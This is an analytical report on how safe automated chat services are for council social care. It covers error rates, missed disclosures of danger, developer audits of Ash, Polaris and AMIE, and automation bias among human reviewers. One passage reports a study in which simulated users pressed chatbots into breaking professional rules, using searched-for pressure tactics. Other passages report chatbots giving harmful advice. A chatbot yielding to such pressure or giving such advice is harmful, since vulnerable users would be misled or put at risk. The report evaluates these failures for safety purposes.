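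Simulated patients who were vague and forgetful harmed triage less than sceptical ones, at least with GPT-OSS-120B, perhaps because obvious confusion leads a model to ask more questions. But a language model playing a confused patient is a weak substitute for a person with dementia, who may forget what the chat said a few hours earlier. The Oxford trial suggests that if she asks again in slightly different words, she could get a different answer, which would leave her with two sets of instructions and no reason to prefer either.

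Automated chat can also endanger users when someone else reads the conversation. An abusive partner or relative who checks the phone will see the question and the reply, so even a correct, caring message about domestic abuse, with a helpline number, could put the user in more danger than no reply. The abuser may be the one typing. A call handler can sometimes hear another voice in the room or a sudden change of tone, but the chat receives only text.

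Each of these errors is harder to recover from when people trust the chatbot because it sounds official. One peer counsellor in the Brown study said the model made quite a few mistakes, but that they knew enough to redirect it. Most people asking a council about care for the first time lack that knowledge.

### One reply or a whole conversation

Some of these failures are visible in a single reply. For example, a council chat should not instruct someone to stop taking methotrexate, whatever came earlier in the conversation. Other failures are visible only to someone who reads the conversation from the beginning.

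Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Crosses the Line*, measured how much more often a chatbot breaks professional rules over a full conversation than in its first reply. They used GPT-4.1 to generate mental-health scenarios in Chinese, each built around a rule such as respecting a client's right to make their own decisions, and kept 1,058 after two experts scored them for quality. A simulated user then pressed the chatbot to break the rule, and software searched for the kind of pressure most likely to succeed. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 7.47% of first replies but in 31.00% of full conversations, which could run to 15 replies. About three-quarters of the conversations in which it broke a rule therefore began with an acceptable reply.

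A longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail, so this result doesn't prove that the model gets worse as a conversation goes on. If each of 15 replies had an independent 7.47% chance of breaking a rule, about 69% of conversations would contain a violation, more than twice the actual figure. The users were also unusually determined, and another language model did the scoring. The result is still useful to a care service because it shows that testing only first replies would have missed most of the conversations that later went wrong.

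The failures differ in how much a checker, whether a person or software, has to see.

| Failure | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| False or outdated answer | The reply and an up-to-date source |
| Missed disclosure | The latest message if the danger is explicit, or the whole conversation if the user only hints at it |
| Agreement with a harmful belief or half a story | The whole conversation, and sometimes the other person's account |
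| Reassurance that delays help | The whole conversation, including the questions that the chat never asked |
| False claim of an action | The reply and the system's record of what it did |
| Medication direction | Usually the reply alone |
| Needless crisis message | The reply and the message that prompted it |

For example, an 80-year-old woman might message the invented council service to ask about shopping deliveries and mention that her nephew has moved in. Two messages later, she says he prefers her not to have visitors. Then she asks how to add a name to her bank account. The chat answers each question correctly, and no single reply looks dangerous. Together, though, her messages suggest that the nephew may be isolating her and getting hold of her money.

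If 20 of the service's 1,000 weekly conversations were like hers, they would contain 120 of the week's 6,000 replies. A checker who saw each reply with only the message before it could approve all 120 without noticing a problem in any of the 20 conversations.

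## How often do deployed systems make serious errors?

Nobody independent seems to have published an error rate for a chat service in social care. The nearest evidence comes from developers in health care, who have measured an American mental-health chatbot, a system that telephones patients, and a medical assistant that Google tested in a Boston clinic. All report very few serious errors. A council can't simply apply these figures to its own chat service, because each is a share of something different. Dangerous messages are also rare, so even hundreds of conversations may contain only a handful.

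### Reading an error rate

An error rate depends heavily on what researchers divide the errors by. The supplier of the hypothetical council service could report the 104 disclosures it misses each year as any of three accurate percentages.

| Share of all | Missed disclosures | Error rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures | 104 of 520 | 20% | 80% |
| Conversations | 104 of 52,000 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
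| Replies | 104 of 312,000 | 0.03% | 99.97% |

The supplier could truthfully advertise the rate per conversation in the bottom row. But when someone writes that there is no food in the house, the check still has a one-in-five chance of missing it. The rate per conversation can also improve without the service becoming safer. If the council promoted the chat for parking-permit questions and doubled its traffic, that rate would halve, but the check would still miss the same 104 disclosures.

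Real data show a similar gap. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the American company Hippocratic AI that talks to patients by phone and fills in forms from their answers. People re-checked every form field in a random 2.5% of calls. In two periods in late 2025, they corrected 0.117% and 0.17% of the fields, but 0.58% and 0.44% of the calls contained at least one error. The rate per call matters because a single wrong field, such as a phone number, can prevent the clinic from reaching a patient.

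The number of errors found also depends on who reviews the conversations and which ones they see. Reviewers who see only the conversations that software has flagged can't find errors in the ones it missed. Reviewers who work for the developer may be more forgiving than outsiders. A language model used as a reviewer may miss the same hints as the model it is checking.

Researchers have to decide whether to count every wrong statement as harm, only advice that could have injured someone, or only cases in which someone was actually harmed. Actual harm is the hardest to measure because researchers have to find users again weeks later, so most studies of chat measure a substitute instead, such as whether a crisis number appeared on the screen.

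### What a clean result proves

Suppose a team checks some disclosures and finds that the service caught every one. That is encouraging, but a service that misses a few could get the same result by chance. What share of disclosures could the service miss and still plausibly produce this result?

Let *p* be the true share of disclosures that the service misses, and *n* the number that the team checks. The service catches each disclosure with probability 1 − *p*, so it catches all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, researchers rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

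(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, if there are no failures in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For Bradford's 1,300 conversations, this gives the earlier figure of one in 430.

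To show that the invented council service misses under 1% of disclosures, the team would need about 300 disclosures without a miss. At ten disclosures a week, that would take 30 weeks and 30,000 conversations. Someone would also have to read all 30,000, because the check doesn't flag the disclosures it misses. At two minutes each, the reading would take 1,000 hours, or about 27 weeks of full-time work.

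A good service may still fail this test. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, it would have only a 22% chance of catching all 300 disclosures. One miss raises the upper bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need around 475 disclosures in total, with no further misses, to support the same claim.

The arithmetic also holds only if the cases are a representative sample and the readers recognise disclosures. A tired reader who misses the same hints as the software will record no error.

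### Ash and its 20,000 conversations

The best public data on real conversations come from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the American company Slingshot AI. The company trained Ash's answering model on psychotherapy records, with identifying details removed, and on examples from experts. A separate classifier checks users' messages for signs of suicide or self-harm, and the app shows a banner with crisis contacts when the classifier confirms suicide risk. The answering model can also give those contacts in its reply, so a user at risk goes without them only if both parts fail.

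*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December. An LLM judge, a language model that scores finished conversations against a written rubric, scored each conversation four times. Two psychologists read every conversation that the judge flagged but the classifier had not, and a third settled any disagreement.

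| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge's runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed risk cases | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Answering model gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| No crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

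The psychologists confirmed 80 cases of suicide or self-harm risk that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the answering model had given crisis resources anyway. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. One user mentioned "SH", an ambiguous term, at the very end of a conversation. Another promised to contact a person, but Ash gave no helpline number. The third wanted to cut herself, and Ash gave her no crisis contacts that day. She later left feedback that the urge had gone after talking to Ash.

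The third case shows the limits of the measure. Stamatis and colleagues counted it as a failure, although the user felt better. They would have counted it as a success if Ash had given her a crisis line number and she had closed the app and hurt herself. The audit provides useful information about whether crisis information reached the screen, but it doesn't measure whether the person was safe.

The same three failures also give very different percentages depending on which conversations are counted. They are 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations and 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged. Stamatis and colleagues report the 0.38% rate, but the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those 800 conversations. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the failure rate is 3.75%, and with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 11%. This last rate is the relevant one for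 a council that wants to know what happens after its classifier misses someone.

The classifier performed much less well alone. Even if all 456 of its detections were genuine, it caught only 85% of the 536 risk cases. Some of the detections were probably false alarms, because nobody confirmed them and only about 1% of a smaller random sample from the same conversations involved risk. At that rate, there were only about 200 genuine cases among the 20,000, and the classifier missed at least 80 of them, or 40%. That estimate is rough, but either way Ash's good result owes a lot to an answering model that could recognise danger itself. Layers like these give less protection the more often they miss the same people.

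### What six cases can show

The audit could not catch disclosures that both the judge and the classifier missed, because those conversations never reached a psychologist. To look for such cases, Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 600 of the 20,000 conversations. Clinicians read them without knowing the judge's or the classifier's results.

The 600 sampled conversations included six identified risk cases, and the answering model had given crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, no failures in 600 conversations gives an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.5%. But because only 1% of the conversations involved risk, a chatbot that failed in 0.5% of all conversations would miss about half of its disclosures. This sample can't rule out that failure rate.

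Dividing by the number of disclosures leads to the same conclusion. The judge also flagged all six cases, and Stamatis and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 54.1% to 100% for its sensitivity. The answering model's result was six out of six too, so the same interval applies to it. To show that Ash misses under 1% of disclosures, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 conversations blind, 50 times as many as they did.

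A miss rate near one half is still unlikely, given that the answering model did well on the 80 cases from the larger audit, but those were all cases the judge had detected. Stamatis and colleagues try to allow for this by dividing the three known failures by the judge's sensitivity, which gives between 3 and about 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations. They assume that the answering model handles disclosures the judge misses as well as those it flags, but a hint too subtle for one language model to detect may well be too subtle for another.

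In September, the researchers sent a conversation to the psychologists if the judge flagged it in at least one of four runs. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three flags. Conversations with one or two flags then went unread. None of the 318 such conversations in September was a failure, which is reassuring, although most of them probably contained no risk.

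Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, and the company helped fund a fifth's research. The researchers included the unflattering cases, but the transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check the judgements. The users had also agreed to share their data for research, and people who refuse may write differently.

A council can copy the audit's method more easily than its result, because the audit covered only suicide and self-harm. Stamatis and colleagues warn that other risks would need their own rubrics and checks by clinicians. For social care, that means writing a rubric for neglect, financial abuse and lack of food, and testing whether social workers agree with the ratings it produces. Users can also express risk in ways a rubric doesn't anticipate. One Ash user had set up a private code of shapes and colours, in which red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote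 only in the code, the classifier did not flag it, but the answering model recognised the code from earlier in the conversation and gave crisis resources.

Most council chats also use a general model, not one trained for therapy. In a test of 30 risky prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, each repeated 100 times, Ash's model gave potentially harmful answers 6.2% of the time, compared with 17% to 52% for six general models. All the models, including Ash's, ran without the instructions and safeguards of a finished product, and some have since been replaced by newer ones. A council therefore shouldn't assume that its general model would make up for 77 of 80 missed cases.

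### Polaris 4 and its 99.9%

Hippocratic AI makes the boldest claim. Its system, Polaris, talks to patients by phone to help them prepare for procedures, book appointments, answer health questionnaires or get normal test results. It does not diagnose. One main language model conducts the conversation, and more than 30 others check for particular problems, such as a confused drug name or an urgent symptom. Its calls resemble fully automated chat in that no person approves what it says.

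In the launch post *Polaris 4*, Mukherjee (2025), the company's chief science officer, claims that 99.9% of all connected calls contained no errors. Reviewers judged that none of the errors in the remaining 0.1% could cause even minor harm.

To find errors, the company has clinicians play patients in test calls, uses language models to score every real call, and has staff review transcripts, incident reports and calls that the system passed to a person. Its published error rates on clinical tasks come from later audits of live calls. But neither the paper's section on clinical safety nor the launch post gives the number of live calls that people audited to arrive at 99.9%, so nobody can work out an upper bound on the error rate. If the audit found no harmful errors in 1,000 calls, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, while finding none in a million calls would be strong evidence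 that such errors are very rare.

In a press release, Hippocratic AI puts the 99.9% figure beside more than 180 million patient interactions, which readers could easily mistake for the number of calls checked. The company's largest published evaluation is smaller and older. Bhimani (2025) writes in *A New Realm of AI Safety & Validation* that 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians judged 307,038 calls. These calls covered four versions of the system, the last of which was Polaris 3.0, according to the abstract of *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*.

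That is still far more evidence than most developers offer. The clinicians flagged possible errors, the company's own nurses decided which were real and how serious they were, and physicians settled the difficult cases. The final version gave correct advice in 99.58% of calls (95% confidence interval 99.53% to 99.63%), which implies a sample of roughly 65,000 calls. If none of them contained an error that could cause severe harm, as the company reports, the upper bound on the rate of such errors is about one in 20,000 calls by the rule of three. At that rate, the invented council service, with 52,000 conversations a year, could expect at most two or three such errors annually.

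The callers in that evaluation were clinicians. A nurse pretending to have chest pain knows which details matter and will probably mention them, but members of the public often don't know what to mention, as the Oxford trial found.

The phrase "all connected calls" also covers conversations that were never completed. When Polaris rang women with normal mammogram results, it connected with 5,019 of them but completed the conversation with only 2,734. A call counts as connected even if the person hangs up after ten seconds, which leaves the software little chance to make a clinical error. Routine calls also produce few emergencies, so a system could be poor at recognising danger and still have a very low error rate per call.

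### Fewer escalations, and two scores for the same system

Mukherjee and colleagues report that the share of calls Polaris escalated fell from 3.4% to 0.77% between June and August 2025. They count a call as escalated if it needed an immediate transfer to a person or a review within 24 hours. Immediate transfers fell from 1.22% to 0.26%. The company presents this as a reduction in needless escalations, and also reports that the newer version made fewer errors in its escalation decisions.

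The escalation rate can fall because the software raises fewer false alarms or because it misses more people in trouble. To tell which has happened, someone has to read a good number of the calls that were not escalated.

If the invented council service escalated 0.77% of its conversations, it would pass about eight a week to staff. The service receives ten disclosures a week, so at least two would not reach a person, even if every escalation were correct. Polaris may well receive disclosures less often on its routine calls. But a council that aimed to escalate fewer than 1% of conversations could meet that target only by leaving some people without help.

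Mukherjee and colleagues report an error rate of 0.07% for the part of Polaris 4 that handles escalation. But Hippocratic AI's newer figures, from its product page *Polaris 5.0*, give Polaris 4 a score of 95.56% on catching urgent symptoms and routing patients to the right clinician. For drug safety, the paper reports an error rate of 0.01%, while the product page gives a score of 87.19%.

The company probably used different tests, and the figures needn't contradict each other. If 95.56% is the share of urgent cases that Polaris 4 handled correctly, it failed in about 4.4% of them. If one call in 63 involved an urgent symptom, that would mean failing in 0.07% of all calls. A hospital buying the system would find the lower figure reassuring, but the higher one is closer to what a patient with chest pain needs to know. At a failure rate of 4.4% per disclosure, the invented council service would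 miss about 23 people a year instead of 104. That would be a great improvement, though a claim of 99.9% would still badly overstate it.

The product page reports much better scores for Polaris 5.0, 99.75% for urgent symptoms and 99.95% for drug safety. It does not give the number of cases each score is based on.

Mukherjee and colleagues also compare Polaris 4 with human clinicians, who they say gave correct advice 81.16% of the time and advice that could cause minor harm 4.12% of the time. The case for automation is strong if those figures are accurate, but the safety section doesn't explain how many clinicians Hippocratic AI tested or on which calls, and the company both built Polaris 4 and chose the test. A council also needs a comparison with the people who answer its own phone line, and Hippocratic AI's figures don't include comparable staff.

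### AMIE with a physician watching

The record for Google's medical assistant, AMIE, is much smaller but more detailed. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested it at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025 (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). The researchers came from Google and the hospital that runs the practice, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study.

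One hundred adults with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. Throughout each conversation, a physician followed the patient's screen over a video call. The physicians had instructions to stop the chat if:

- someone seemed at immediate risk of harm
- the conversation with AMIE caused the patient significant distress
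- they saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to end it

They never stopped a conversation. By the rule of three, the upper bound for conversations that need stopping is 3%, but that is a little optimistic. Halfway through, the researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model with a faster one because replies had become slow, so the study covers about 50 conversations with each of two systems, and the bound for either one alone is 6%. At that rate, the invented council service would have 60 conversations a week that somebody should have stopped.

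A conversation can contain errors even if the physician doesn't stop it. No conversation was stopped, but on three occasions the physician spoke to the patient during the conversation or at the end. One wanted to rule out a possible emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future. None of these situations met the criteria for stopping, but without the physician the patients would not have received the extra question, the safety advice or the correction.

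The researchers also followed patients up by checking their medical records eight weeks after each appointment, which few studies of chatbots do. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Other physicians, who did not know which plans came from AMIE, found no significant difference in safety between its treatment plans and those of the clinicians who saw the patients. The patients never received AMIE's plans, however, so the study did not measure what happens when patients follow them.

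The study left out many of the people a care service would worry about most. The researchers excluded mental-health complaints and pregnancy, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. Patients needed good English, and they needed a laptop or desktop computer so that the supervising physician could see the screen. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits in that period, but about half of the participants were under 50. Participants also knew a physician was watching, which may have made them more careful about what they wrote.

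Even with this screening, two of the 114 patients who started wanted to discuss something the study excluded, in one case a mental-health problem. In both cases the clinic had recorded a different reason for the visit. A council that labels its chat "for non-urgent advice" can expect the same problem, probably more often, because none of its staff will have spoken to the user first.

Brodeur and colleagues compare their result with other supervised trials that rarely needed a clinician to step in. In one, a physician had to rate each reply from Mo, a French company's chatbot, within 15 minutes. In another, staff monitored every reply from Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and contacted patients after an inappropriate reply or a safety concern. These trials support careful expansion with clinicians close by, but they can't show what would happen without clinicians, because supervisors' immediate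 corrections keep errors from causing harm.

### Where an independent figure could come from

Developers wrote or co-wrote all three sets of results, so the same organisation usually chose the cases, the measure of harm and the headline figure. This doesn't make the results false, and developers are often the only people with access to the conversations.

The evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which found the tool's advice not urgent enough in about half of clear emergencies, comes closer to an outside test of a product that the public can use. It counted failures per emergency, not per conversation, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is far more dangerous than Ash or Polaris. If emergencies made up 1% of conversations, a tool that mishandled half of them would fail this way in only 0.5% of conversations, and Ash's random sample can't rule out such a pattern. Some of the apparent difference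 between alarming outside tests and reassuring company reports may come from their different denominators.

A council could measure the miss rate per disclosure within days, instead of waiting 30 weeks for enough real disclosures. Testers from outside the council could pose as invented users, as Healthwatch Hackney's volunteers did by phone, and send 300 messages with a disclosure hidden in each. Social workers and people who have used care services should write the messages, because a software team would probably invent the kinds of disclosure it would notice itself. Even good testers won't think of everything, and nobody testing Ash would have come up with the code of shapes and colours. So the council would still need someone to read a random sample of real conversations, including those that no software had flagged.

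Tests like this can show that a service is bad much faster than they can show that it is good. If the invented council service misses one disclosure in five, 30 test messages would reveal about six misses, and the chance of finding none is roughly one in 800. Two people could write and send those messages in an afternoon, before the chat opens to the public.

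## Does a human check on every response prevent harm?

If a chat service misses one disclosure in five in testing, having someone read each reply before it goes out would prevent some harm. How much depends on the share of flawed replies that reviewers notice, and people who check a machine's work often accept its mistakes.

### What a reviewer adds

Staff know things that the model doesn't, for example that the housing office moved last week or that the lunch club in the directory has closed. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a language model's drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted general answers to local practice and patients' expectations.

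A reviewer can also stop a harmful reply that no designer anticipated. Almost anyone on the staff of the eating disorders charity would have blocked Tessa's advice to cut calories. A person who approves a reply can also be held accountable for it, which is partly why laws often require human oversight.

Human review can remove many errors. According to *For the record*, which surveys software that writes clinical notes, it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But errors in those notes were so common that reviewers had good reason to look for them. Clinicians can also usually compare a note with their own memory of the appointment, while a council reviewer has only the conversation on the screen.

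### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily and discount evidence against them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a professional follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. For a council reviewer, approving a promise of free respite care is an error of commission, and approving a good answer about stairlifts without asking about the mother's empty fridge is an error of omission.

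*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement, a breast screening experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each image had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
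|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. These percentages don't apply directly to a council, because the task was reading images, no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and a clinic would soon stop using a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

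*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses less accurate than they were without advice. It also reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to check, and that adding an explanation to the output doesn't reliably help.

Wrong advice may mislead reviewers whether it comes from a person or a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it had. If council reviewers respond the same way, a junior colleague's faulty drafts would mislead them too, and telling staff to distrust AI would only partly solve the problem.

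*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. Doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote notes that were indistinguishable from those of doctors without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, although the doctors may have resisted the chatbot's suggestions or hardly used them. The trial also doesn't show how they would have responded to a plausible mistake by the chatbot.

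### AI drafts in real clinics

Hospitals already give clinicians AI-written drafts of replies to patients' messages, which are close to what a council reviewer would handle. These clinicians don't seem to approve drafts automatically. In a Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the draft in 58% of cases, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227 messages, about a quarter. In New York, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of their drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025).

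Careful review takes time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts and that the time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, suggests that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

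A clinician who dislikes a draft can delete it and write their own reply that evening, but a council reviewer has someone waiting and more drafts arriving, so the easiest option is to approve.

The errors that get past clinicians are probably also the ones that matter most in social care. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used language models to count errors in drafts, and found 60% fewer in the drafts clinicians chose to use (0.27 per draft against 0.69). But missed escalations, missing safety advice and other subtle failures of reasoning made up a larger share of the errors in those drafts. To notice a missing warning, a busy reader has to think about what the reply should have contained. The study counted errors before any editing, so clinicians may have fixed some of these omissions before sending.

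### When errors are rare

A reviewer's attention also declines when there is little to find. In classic research from the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the long watches of wartime radar operators. His volunteers watched a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and had to respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

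Someone reviewing mostly good replies has much the same job as someone watching a dial, waiting for a rare event among hundreds of normal ones, though reviewers might stay attentive longer because conversations are more interesting. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) argues against reviewing every reply partly on these grounds, but three of its five authors work for Grow Therapy, whose coaching chatbot runs without such review.

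Boredom is only part of the explanation. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test where a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed AI-written drafts of company financial figures and could look up individual lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. In another experiment, 30% of the drafts contained errors, but the researchers told the model that only 3% did, and it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. These experiments didn't involve people, but the model can't get bored, so expecting few errors was enough to reduce its checking.

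If human reviewers behave similarly, they will catch a smaller share of flawed replies as the chat system improves. Suppose the invented council service improves its model so that 1% of its 6,000 weekly replies are flawed instead of 5%, and the reviewers relax and catch half of the flawed replies instead of 80%. The number of flawed replies that reach users each week then falls from 60 of 300 to 30 of 60. The better model is still worth having, but it only halves the number of flawed replies that reach users, even though it drafts a fifth as many.

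### Caddy and its supervisors

Caddy, an AI assistant for staff at Citizens Advice, is the best British example of human review in an advice service. Citizens Advice is a network of about 250 local charities that give free advice on benefits, debt, housing and other problems. Its Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford branch developed Caddy with the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI).

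According to *Building Caddy* (2025), published by SCVO, the umbrella body for Scottish charities, the client talks only to an adviser, who enters a question into Caddy. The software searches trusted sources, such as GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance, and a language model drafts an answer. A supervisor then approves or rejects the draft. *Introducing Caddy* explains that the adviser sees only approved answers or, after a rejection, the supervisor's comments. Each approved answer therefore passes through two trained people before it reaches the client, and the adviser can ask the client questions before passing anything on.

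The government's case study, *Caddy*, reports a randomised trial in which 80% of answers were good enough to pass to advisers without revision. An answer took about four minutes, including the supervisor's check; Stanford Law School puts the earlier time at ten minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as a control group to report confidence in their advice. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that they were also one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem, and that the results come from over 1,000 calls.

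These are good results for a tool that helps staff, but they are weaker evidence about the safety of review. Stanford Law School treats the 80% approval rate as the share of answers that were correct. But approval shows only that a supervisor saw nothing wrong, and supervisors may have approved some wrong answers, as the radiologists did. A second supervisor would have to check a sample of approved answers to find out how many. Advisers' confidence also has a drawback, since a confident adviser is less likely to question an approved mistake.

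Caddy's supervisors changed or rejected about one answer in five, so they have more reason to keep reading carefully than reviewers of a very accurate chat would.

Caddy has since grown, and by September 2026 i.AI's *Building better frontline services* listed over 40 offices using it and more than 70 on the waiting list. It says Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed", whereas the earlier case study said that staff always reviewed them. The change in wording may mean little, but in 2025 one of the project's speakers told SCVO that the supervisor was "a crucial safeguard" and that there were plans to automate consistently correct answers. Citizens Advice could relax the supervisor's check and still have an adviser between the model and the client, whereas in a council's chat the reviewer is the only person between them.

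### A hundred hours a week

The invented council service sends 6,000 replies a week. Reviewing them all at one minute each takes 100 hours. If 1% are flawed, reviewers will see 60 flawed replies a week, and any they miss will reach users.

| Share of flawed replies caught | Stopped each week | Sent each week | Sent each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 48 | 2,496 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 1,560 |
| 80% | 48 | 12 | 624 |
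| 95% | 57 | 3 | 156 |

If reviewers catch half of the flawed replies, they spend three hours and 20 minutes for each one they stop. That time could be well spent if the reply would have left somebody without insulin, and poorly spent if it gave the wrong opening hours for a library.

An average catch rate can also hide the worst errors. Suppose 40 of the 60 flawed replies contain a false statement and 20 ignore a disclosure of danger. If reviewers catch 26 of the false statements and four of the ignored disclosures, they have caught half the flawed replies, but 16 people who disclosed danger still receive a reply that ignores it. Each reviewer should also follow whole conversations, or the hints from the woman whose nephew has moved in could be split between six reviewers.

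Reviewers will probably need more than a minute per reply if they edit as well as read. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports on a pilot in which advisers checked AI-drafted letters to people in debt. Over 45% of the letters needed no changes, and another 47% needed edits that took less than two or three minutes. Chat replies are shorter than letters, but if the council's reviewers spent two extra minutes on one reply in five, the weekly total would rise to 140 hours.

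The council also has to staff quiet hours. A hundred hours of reading a week is less than three full-time jobs, but keeping one reviewer on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, or about four and a half jobs before holidays and sickness. One reviewer still couldn't keep up in a busy period. If 75 drafts arrive in an hour and the reviewer can read 60, 15 are still unread when the hour ends, and the last of those users waits a quarter of an hour for a reply.

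With Caddy's four-minute turnaround, a conversation with six replies would include 24 minutes of waiting, and the service's users would together wait 400 hours a week. Most people asking about a blue badge could put up with that, but someone who has just written that they have taken all their tablets can't wait that long. If the council reviews replies only from nine to five on weekdays, someone who sends a message at six on Friday evening waits 63 hours for an answer. Even a mediocre immediate reply would have been much better than that silence if it included an emergency number. A flawed reply might have been worse, but most replies aren't flawed.

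A council can avoid part of this dilemma by having software immediately send a message, written in advance by staff, that lists emergency numbers. A person then reviews the rest of the reply. But unless every user gets that message, the software has to recognise emergencies, which it was already failing to do when the council decided to add a reviewer.

### Making review work better

Supporters of review can fairly answer that much of this evidence comes from badly designed checks. Poor results from reviewers who spend hours with nothing to catch don't show that human review is useless. There are at least three ways to design a better check.

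The council could plant test errors in the queue, as airports do when they add images of fictional weapons to luggage scans. If it adds 250 flawed drafts from invented conversations each week, about 5% of what reviewers read will be flawed instead of 1%. The extra reading takes about four hours a week. After one week, managers will also know the reviewers' catch rate to within about six percentage points, which they could not learn from ordinary reviewing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests giving people accurate expectations of how a system performs, but if a system is right 99% of the time, accurate expectations might encourage light checking. Planted errors raise the error rate that reviewers should expect. The planted drafts have to be realistic, because reviewers who learn to recognise them will catch them and check the rest less carefully.

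Limiting workload is simpler. If attention fades after about half an hour, reviewers can alternate between reviewing and other work, such as ringing people back. This spreads the 100 hours over more staff without increasing the total. Alternating tasks doesn't remove automation bias, since the radiologists went wrong after only ten correct suggestions, but training may help. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 resident doctors, those with more radiology training were far less susceptible to wrong AI estimates, although the sample was too small to show how much training is enough.

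The council could also review only high-risk replies. The check described earlier flags 107 of the 1,000 weekly conversations, eight of which contain a disclosure. Reviewers could spend three minutes on each of the roughly 640 replies in these conversations and still finish in 32 hours. If the extra time and the higher proportion of real disclosures help them recognise 90% of the disclosures they see, they will find about seven of the week's ten. Reviewers who read everything quickly and recognise half will find five.

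More generally, selective review finds more disclosures than full review if

*s* × *h* > *a*

where *s* is the sensitivity of the check, *h* is the share of disclosures that reviewers recognise among flagged conversations, and *a* is the share they recognise when they read everything. With *s* at 80% and *h* at 90%, full review is better only if reviewers who read everything can recognise more than 72%. That might be possible for a small service with experienced staff and little traffic.

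Under selective review, nobody reads the two disclosures that the check misses or the replies that went out before the first flag, a drawback that the formula leaves out. A compromise is to show reviewers everything and highlight the risky conversations, but this could make them less careful with the others. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which incorrect prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers that they had found without it.

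### Leaving the check to the user

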